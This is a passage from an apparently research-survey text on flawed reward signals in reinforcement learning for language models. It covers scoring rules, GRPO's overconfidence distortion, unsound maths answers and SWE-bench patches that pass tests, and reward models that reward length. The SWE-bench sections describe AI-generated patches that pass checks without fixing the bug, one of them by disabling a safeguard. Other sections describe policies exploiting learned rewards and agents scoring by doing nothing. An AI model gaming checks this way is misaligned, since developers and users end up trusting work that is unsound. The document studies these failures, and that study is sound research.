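The proposed remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters and replaces each episode's return with its cluster's average. One network assigns the clusters, and a second is trained to predict from them what the environment will do next. The first network is trained to make its clusters useless for that prediction but useful for predicting the agent's actions. In the gambling example, a cluster might hold all the episodes that took the same action, whether they won or lost. The model then learns to predict actions from these averages, so asking it for a return of 1 leads to the safe action.

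They tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games that involve chance. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column, and half of the recorded games came from a player that only stacked pieces there. The other game was a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average return, with 1 as the maximum. CQL is an established method that learns the average value of each action.

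| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four may be a misprint. Paster and colleagues write elsewhere that return-conditioned agents got no more than 0.2 on this game, and a version with a simpler network got 0.24. On 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

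ESPER works only if it learns a usable model of the environment, and its clusters can vary from run to run. In *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), Yang and colleagues gave a counterexample to the theorem in an early draft of the ESPER paper, and the corrected theorem requires a policy that remembers the whole episode.

### Separating skill from luck

Learning from failures as well as successes gives the right answer on average, but it can take a very long time. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a football match. Alice, a beginner, plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the odds were even beforehand, so the expected reward was 0. Everything Alice did, including her mistakes, therefore gets an advantage of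 +1.

Over many matches with teammates of varying strength, Alice's mistakes would lose their credit. Mesnard and colleagues try to remove that credit after one match by changing the baseline, the expected reward that the algorithm subtracts. Megan's strength is known once the match is over, and a baseline that accounts for it is close to +1, so Alice's advantage is close to 0.

The baseline may use only information that Alice's own action did not influence. Otherwise it would subtract her contribution along with Megan's. In the extreme case, every advantage becomes 0 and she learns nothing, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. They proved that if the information is independent of the action, the update is still correct on average and the advantage estimates vary no more than before. In practice, one network extracts the information from the whole episode, and a second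 network is trained to predict the agent's action from it. The first network is penalized when the second predicts correctly.

One of their experiments sends the agent through three rooms. The first contains a key that gives no reward, the second contains ten apples, and the third has a door that gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key. Each apple is worth 1 or 10, which the environment picks at random for each episode, so the random variation in apple rewards is much larger than the reward for having the key. A standard method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while theirs learned the task quickly. When every apple was worth 1, the standard method did as well as theirs.

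In a simpler task with almost no randomness, however, the new method did worse than the standard one. Its hindsight information still partly revealed which action the agent had taken, so the method attributed some of the reward from the agent's own actions to luck.

GRPO uses a simple version of this idea by comparing rollouts on the same task. This cancels the luck of drawing an easy task, but not luck within a single rollout.

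In later work, *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits an agent's return into a part that its actions caused and a part outside its control, and uses the split to learn from episodes that a different policy produced. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test in which an early choice leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its last action, about a hundred steps later, is correct. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides almost at once whether the agent gets about the same reward, so an agent that plays the skill branch well gets twice as much on average. Methods that could not carry credit back over the long delay settled on the luck branch, even though they learned from every episode, because the coin flips produced rewards during training before the agent had learned the skill.

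### Scoring honest forecasts

Guesses and gambles are both less troublesome if the model must also state its odds and the reward depends on them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is the negative of this score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, while the honest forecast of 70% gets −0.09 if it happens and −0.49 if it does not. Over many such events, the overconfident forecaster averages −0.30 and the honest one −0.21.

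In general, if the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the average reward is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, so the average reward is highest when q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities give the best expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is also proper.

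Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this to reasoning models. In their method, RLCR, the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that score. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. A blind guess among four options earns about 0.06 on average if the model reports 25% confidence and −0.5 if it claims certainty. Unlike the penalty for errors, this reward still encourages guessing, but it also encourages the model to report low confidence when it guesses.

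Not every proper score would work here. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose. Damani and colleagues proved that the reward favours correct answers with any proper score whose values stay within suitable bounds, but the logarithmic score does not meet this condition.

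They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
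|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.7%. The separate confidence model also reached 0.10, so RLCR's main advantage over it may be that RLCR needs only one model. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, which suggests that most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

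An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A flawed positive with 100% confidence still earns the full reward of 1.

### An update that rewards overconfidence

A proper score can still produce overconfident forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast truly random events, with the logarithmic score as the reward. In a synthetic test, 10,000 yes-or-no questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% for categories below one half and 99% for those above it, giving a calibration error of 0.24. When they removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the error fell to 0.002.

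Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the rollouts in a group forecast 80% while the other half forecast 90%. The 90% forecasts score 0.12 more if the event happens and 0.69 less if it does not. On average they lose by 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69, or about −0.04, so training should favour the honest 80% forecast. But all the rollouts in a group face the same outcome, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gap between the two forecasts the same size whether or not the event happens. The 90% forecasts then get +1 when it happens and −1 when it does not, for an average of +0.6, so training favours them instead. The same calculation then favours 95% over 90%.

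Bereket and Leskovec found the same effect in real data. They used results from a large laboratory screen to train Qwen3-4B to forecast whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a chosen pattern of gene activity in cells. On genes held out of training, the model trained with GRPO had a calibration error of 0.29, compared with 0.036 without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same, 67% and 68%, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Damani and colleagues got well-calibrated confidence from a modified version of GRPO, so the distortion depends on the details of the algorithm and the task.

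### When averaging removes luck

Averaging works best when the learner makes the same choice many times and chance decides each result independently. Option A gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while option B always gives 0.5. A single try of A looks better than B in 10% of cases, the average of three tries in 2.8%, and the average of five in 0.9%.

A learner needs far more samples to detect rare large losses. Suppose a gamble pays 1 in 99% of cases and loses 200 in the rest, for an average of about −1. A learner that tries it 50 times has a 61% chance of never encountering the loss, and until it does, the gamble looks twice as good as B. It would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of encountering the loss. This matters for agents that act in the world, where a risky action can save time in nearly every training episode and cause serious damage in a few.

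No amount of data will help if a filter has already removed the failures, because only episodes that returned 1 remain, and option A succeeded in all of them.

Guesses raise a different difficulty because repeated tries at the same question do not give independent results. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has chosen an answer, that answer is either right or wrong. If the key to a four-option multiple-choice question is C, a policy that guesses C earns the reward every time training returns to that question, and more samples only strengthen the guess. The luck averages out across different questions, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so training needs many of them to weaken the habit. If training often revisits a small set of questions, the model can instead memorize the guesses that happened to be right.

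## Answer checks and test suites that pass unsound work

Answer checks, test suites and checks on the final state of an agent's environment examine only part of the work they score. Several research teams have had people review work that such checks accepted. The share the reviewers found unsound ranges from about a tenth of the code patches in one study to about a third of the mathematical solutions in another, and it depends heavily on what they counted as unsound.

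### Right answers from wrong mathematics

In RLVR on mathematics problems, models are typically prompted to put their final answer in a box, and the checker grades only what is in the box. The form of the question can hide further errors. Competition problems often use the sum m + n as the answer instead of the fraction m/n, so that the answer is a whole number. If the correct probability is 7/22 and faulty reasoning gives 9/20, both sums are 29, and the checker passes a response with the wrong probability.

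In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example to illustrate numerical coincidence, one of six kinds of flawed positive they identified. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then collected four responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Four annotators, with some help from automated sorting, looked for flaws in the responses whose answers were correct. They discarded five problems, one because it needed a diagram and four because they could not judge the solutions with confidence.

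| Kind of flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Finds n² + n even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is |
| Miracle steps | 21 | After confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 |
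| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

Some of these flaws need much more luck than others to produce a right answer. Dividing by x without ruling out zero is a lapse in rigour, but the method still works on most problems. Cancelling a shared digit gives the right result for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, but for almost no other nontrivial two-digit fractions. The most common flaw in the table is also one of the mildest, so the count of flawed positives isn't a count of methods that would fail on the next problem.

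In one geometry problem, a model reached the correct answer by a method that would fail on a similar problem. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model undid the three operations one at a time but counted each as a full round, so it reversed only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because two rounds of this process return every point to its starting place, and so do six. If the process had shifted the point sideways instead of reflecting it in the x-axis, each round would have raised the point by 2. The correct start would then have been 12 units below the final point, but the model's method would have moved it down only 4.

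The model's response to another problem had several flaws. The problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy a given equation. After two failed guesses, the model wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It tested the pair only for n = 1, then declared it the only solution. It also made a calculation error that did not affect the answer.

Mang and colleagues also had annotators label correct answers from this model and from a second model they had trained with a different reward. Unsound reasoning was much more common on the harder benchmarks.

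| Benchmark | Correct answers labelled | Reasoning unsound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (50 questions) | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (50 questions) | 236 | 124 | 53% |
| All four | 859 | 304 | 35% |

The overall figure is consistent with the FAPO paper, which proposes a training method aimed at this problem and estimates that 20% to 40% of correct rollouts are flawed positives. But both models in the table were small, and the annotators applied a strict standard, counting every one of the six listed lapses.

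Larger models make the same kinds of error. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which their outcome-trained model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 answered each question once, and annotators checked the reasoning behind their correct answers. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. On one question about two rectangles with four corners on the same line, all the models overlooked that the corners could lie in more than one order.

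The selection favoured questions whose answers a model can reach by unsound reasoning, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary questions. They also do not describe current models. The rate for o4-mini may be too high, because the model tended to leave out intermediate steps and the annotators could not always tell whether those steps were valid.

### Where miracle steps come from

When a model writes the correct answer after a failed derivation, the answer must have come from somewhere else. To test whether their model could produce answers without reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it output only a final answer and used beam search to collect its 64 leading candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them in 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flawed positive.

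They take this as evidence that the model had memorized some answers from its pre-training data, and they consider several other explanations. The problems were probably too hard to solve without working through them, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones in a single attempt even when it could reason. Random guessing can't explain the result either. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions, which are harder to guess, yet the correct answer turned up about as often.

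An informed guess is harder to rule out. For a problem whose answer was 540, the candidates included 480, 600, 900, 960, 1,080 and 1,200. A model could reach these round numbers by combining quantities in the question, without having seen the answer. The 63% rate for the other flawed positives also shows that the model often had the answer available even when it made no sudden jump. Mang and colleagues accept that the link between miracle steps and memorization is only a correlation.

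The effect on training is similar whichever explanation is right. A recalled answer is correct every time training returns to the question, so averaging doesn't weaken recall as it would an unreliable shortcut.

### Scoring the derivation with a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a reward for the whole derivation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics give points for specific actions, such as checking that a divisor is not zero or stating how one step leads to the next, and are meant to suit any valid method. Gemini also marked a large set of sample solutions, and a small model learned to predict those marks. The small model's predicted mark served as the reward in a training run that was otherwise identical to the first, with the same base model and about 9,000 problems.

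The main measure was Verified Pass@1024, which counts a correct answer only if a judge accepts its reasoning, as Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K does. On AIME 2024 it was 26.7% for the model trained on answers and 62.6% for the model trained on rubric scores. Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher for the second model, at about 84% compared with about 58%, so that model found more correct answers as well as giving better reasons for them.

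The mix of flaws changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions only from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips. In the geometry problem above, for example, the rubric-trained model derived the answer from the fact that two rounds bring the point back, but then miscalculated one point while checking its work.

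Gemini models wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and judged the results, so part of the improvement could reflect a better fit to Gemini's marking standards, though human checks found no sign that the judge favoured the rubric-trained model. Because of the cost, Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini scoring without a rubric, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of a strong marker. Of the solutions that received a rubric score of 10 out of 10, 17.6% were still flawed, compared with 98.2% of those that received 0.

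Mang and colleagues compared two trained models, so their result is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that training on answers can improve reasoning relative to the base model.

### How a faulty patch passes its tests

For code, the usual checker is a test suite. Each test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so the suite doesn't check how the program handles other inputs. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 Python projects. A model receives the project's code and an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, and writes a patch, a set of edits to resolve it. The checker then runs tests from the developers' own fix. The patch must pass the tests that failed before that fix without breaking those that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that 93 software developers screened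 for OpenAI.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an issue in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values needed to handle missing data. One AI-generated patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the developers' test because the test covered only data with gaps in both columns, which still had matching lengths after the removal. When Yu and colleagues tested data with gaps in x alone, the function stopped with an error.

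The patch probably has a worse fault that their extra test would also miss. If x lacks a value in row 3 and y lacks one in row 5, both columns lose one value, so the lengths match and no error appears. But the x values from rows 4 and 5 are then paired with the y values from rows 3 and 4, and the function would fit a curve to points that were never in the data.

A patch can also remove a bug's symptom by disabling a safeguard. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an issue in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In one mode, creating a point with real coordinates produced an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not allowed, because the check for imaginary numbers was faulty. The developers fixed the check, but the AI-generated patch disabled it in that mode. The patch removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests,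 but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

### Audits of patches counted as solved

Wang and colleagues examined the 877 passing patches that three coding tools produced on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed. This alone lowered the tools' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

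To find errors that the developers' tests also missed, they used a language model to write new tests that either the AI-generated patch or the developers' patch would pass and the other would fail. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct. For the other 51, the issue did not specify the behaviour in enough detail to decide.

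Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. Six resolved it only for some inputs, three made harmful unrelated changes, and two contained programming errors in code that no test had reached. Wang and colleagues extrapolated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' success rates by about 6 percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%, so the result depends mostly on how one treats unwritten requirements.

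An earlier audit, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), examined passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from one older tool, SWE-Agent with GPT-4. It classed 12.5% of them as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete. The two estimates are hard to compare directly because the tools and the reviewers' standards differ.

Yu and colleagues covered many more tools. They had a language model write additional tests and flagged tasks on which an AI-generated patch and the developers' patch gave different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed the flagged tasks. Across SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite, they found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On the 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. On the 23 in SWE-bench Lite, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong. These rates cover only tasks known to have weak tests, and the rates across each whole benchmark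 would be lower.

The program that read the test results also had faults. It searched the log for test names, but when an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment as a test name. In one task it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362", which did not exist, and lost the real one. Repairing the program exposed 64 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had counted as passing. Adding the wrong patches found by the new tests and removing overlaps brought the total to 345. So a suite can include the right test and still pass faulty code if the reward calculation loses that test's result.

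### Whether maintainers would accept the work

A patch that passes every reasonable test can still fall short of the standard software projects apply. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-generated patches without being told who had written them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took the patches from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes.

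METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Because reviewers disagree about what is good enough, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models scored on average 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests.

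The maintainers rejected patches mainly for not resolving the issue, breaking other code, or being poorly written. Only the first two reasons concern whether the program works. A badly written patch that works is a false positive only if the intended property is that a project could use the code. METR's figure of one half doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' 11%, because maintainers hold patches to a higher standard.

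Test scores can rise while hidden failures also increase. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed both the tests and the maintainers' review, but more also passed the tests without resolving the issue. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

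These audits all concern benchmarks whose tests the tools did not see. In RLVR, the policy usually can't read the tests either, but it is updated on their results thousands of times. Automatic program repair is a closer comparison, because repair tools often search for an edit that makes a given test suite pass. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which only 11 of 84 patches that passed the tests were correct, and another in which most passing patches amounted to deleting the feature under test. Those tools were much cruder than language models, but their results suggest that the share of faulty passes can rise when a system searches against the tests directly.

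### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found in an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026. Developers write tests to confirm one particular change, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same issue. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentioned.

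GRPO lowers the probability of a correct solution that the tests reject whenever other rollouts in its group pass. The same test suite can also pass incorrect solutions if it omits important inputs while requiring unimportant details.

Estimates of how often tests reject correct work vary with the sample. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The sample was small and came from three projects, so the rate could be higher elsewhere in the benchmark.

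Adding tests to catch faulty patches can cause more valid patches to be rejected. Wang et al. and Yu et al. both generated new tests by comparing a patch with the developers' own, and both had people examine the differences before calling a patch wrong. Without that review, every undocumented choice the developers made would become a requirement. Most of the 77 patches Wang et al. inspected differed from the developers' version in ways the issue did not specify. A reward that penalized all of them would teach the policy to imitate the developers' solution instead of resolving the issue.

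### Checking the state an agent leaves behind

When an agent acts in an environment such as a desktop, a website or a company's records, the checker often compares the final state with the state that a correct run should produce. This allows for different routes to the same result, but the comparison doesn't show how the agent got there, or whether it did anything at all.

Suppose a customer asks a service agent to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow the agent to cancel. The agent should look up the booking, refuse and explain why, leaving the records unchanged. An agent that crashes immediately or returns an empty message also leaves the records unchanged, so it earns the same reward.

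If the correct outcome in 30 of 100 tasks is to leave the records unchanged, an agent that does nothing scores 30%. A weak agent that attempts every task might complete 10% of the other 70 and wrongly change the records in half of the 30, for a total of 22%. In this invented example, the agent would score higher by doing nothing until it became more capable. Training would then reinforce inaction on those 30 tasks, unless the checker also required an explanation or evidence that the agent had looked up the booking. Developers can easily detect the problem by running an agent that does nothing and counting how many tasks it passes.

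A check may also cover too little of the final state. Many computer-use agents learn from rewards based on screenshots, but a screenshot may not show whether a file was saved or what it contains. If the task is to add notes to every slide of a presentation, a screenshot of the last slide can look right even though an earlier slide has no notes.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such judges with programs that inspect the environment directly, on recorded agent runs from desktop, mobile and web tasks. Three methods that used only the recorded screenshots agreed with the programs 63% to 65% of the time. Letting the judge send a second model into the live environment to look for missing evidence raised agreement to between 68% and 70%, and a small model did about as well as GPT-5.4 as the judge. Training the small model to decide what to inspect and when to stop raised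 its agreement to 74%.

The disagreements include both successful runs that a judge rejected and failed runs that it passed, so these figures are not rates of unsound passes. The programs that supplied the reference verdicts are also final-state checks and can miss the same things as other such checks. If one of these programs passes an agent that did nothing, a judge that rejects the run for inaction counts as wrong.

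## Reward models and graders that respond to the wrong feature

Fixed checkers need something definite to check, such as an answer key, a test suite or a final state. They can't determine whether an explanation is clear or a reply is helpful, so developers instead train a reward model on human judgements or use a language model as a judge. Either can match human judgements on ordinary outputs while responding to a feature that merely tends to accompany good ones, such as length.

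### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give either a number, so the training data usually consist of pairs with one answer marked as preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.2 for A gives about 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

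Human comparisons constrain only the differences in score between the answers compared. If the longer answer were better in every pair, a reward model that scored length and one that scored quality would both rank every pair correctly, and the data could not distinguish them.

Suppose instead that the better answer is the longer one in 90% of pairs. A scorer that measures only length is then 90% accurate, both on the training pairs and on new pairs from the same source, but it does no better than chance on pairs of equal length. The data now contain some evidence against it, because a scorer that measures quality would be right every time. But only one pair in ten provides that evidence, and quality is much harder to compute than length. Annotators' mistakes make the two scorers even harder to tell apart. If annotators pick the better answer only 60% of the time, regardless of length, a perfect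 quality scorer matches 60% of their choices and the length scorer matches 58%.

Length and quality are correlated in these pairs because of how the answers were produced, but a policy can vary them separately. Suppose it can write either a sound answer of 200 words or an unsound one padded to 400. The length scorer always gives the padded answer a higher score, so its accuracy on this choice is zero, and training makes padding more common. Once every rollout reaches the maximum length, all of them earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal about quality.

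A scorer can take quality into account and still reward the wrong feature. If it gives up to ten points for quality plus one point per 100 words, adding 500 words of padding earns as much as raising the quality mark from 3 to 8, and is far easier.

### Length in practice

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the role of length in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a policy on a reward model's scores and penalizes it for drifting too far from the starting model. They used a small Llama model and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, judged by humans. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogue replies that a model wrote when instructed to be helpful or unhelpful.

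Training on WebGPT raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Only 2% of the rise in reward occurred within bins, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. The 2% figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a heavier drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the figure was still only 15%.

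In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Data | Reward gain within length bins | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Preferences matched by always choosing the longer answer |
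|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 63.1% |

The simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers. As a control, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens but won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length had therefore improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

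Length predicts preference only weakly in these data, with accuracy far below the 90% in the invented example (see the last column of the table). Yet among answers to the same WebGPT question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The training records suggest that a few easy pairs shaped the scores. In most pairs, the two answers' scores remained nearly equal. When the scores did move clearly apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether or not it was the preferred one.

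Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so before balancing it had probably learned mostly to favor length. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, balancing eliminated the correlation. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and annotators preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time.

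### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this accuracy can reveal little about the resulting policy. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts. The labels came from a known true reward, so they contained no human error, and the reward models received all the information they needed. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

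| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon should get as close to the mouth as possible. Most recorded attempts approached from the front, and the learned reward used the signed difference in position instead of the distance. Both measures are 20 when the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it arrives. When the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 20 but the signed difference is −20, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth. As a result, the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

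In the reaching task, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the recorded attempts. The policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any recorded attempt. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model. The same fix did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position did affect the true reward and the reward model had only learned its effect incorrectly.

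The policies did optimize the learned reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on that reward scored 277 on it, while the competent policy scored 124. Higher validation accuracy did not guarantee a better reward model. In experiments with imperfect labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Missing information can harm a reward model even when the policy can do the task without it. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model the spoon's position but no information about whether the food stayed on the spoon. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food.

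*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure "reward confusion" and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal despite a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent rewarded for getting the coin can learn to run right instead. Reward confusion would occur if every comparison came from such levels and the reward model learned to give higher scores for moving right. Even a policy that optimized that reward perfectly would miss a coin placed elsewhere.

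### What a low error guarantees

A reward model that is accurate on its training data is also accurate on the policy's outputs if the policy produces no output much more often than it occurs in those data. If the reward model's average error on the training outputs is ε, and the policy produces no output more than C times as often as it occurs in the training data, then the average error on the policy's outputs is at most C × ε. For example, if ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 1.5, the average error is at most 0.015.

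Optimization can make a policy produce some outputs far more often than they appear in the data, which magnifies any errors in their rewards. Suppose 1% of the outputs in the data are worthless but get a reward of 1 instead of 0, while every other output correctly gets 0.5. The average error on the data is only 0.01. A policy that maximizes this reward produces only worthless outputs, 100 times as often as they appear in the data, so the average error on its outputs is 1. For outputs absent from the data, a low average error on the data guarantees nothing.

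The drift penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model can score reliably. But the penalty may need a learned estimate of how far the policy has moved, and training can exploit that estimate too. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty of this kind, performance got worse.

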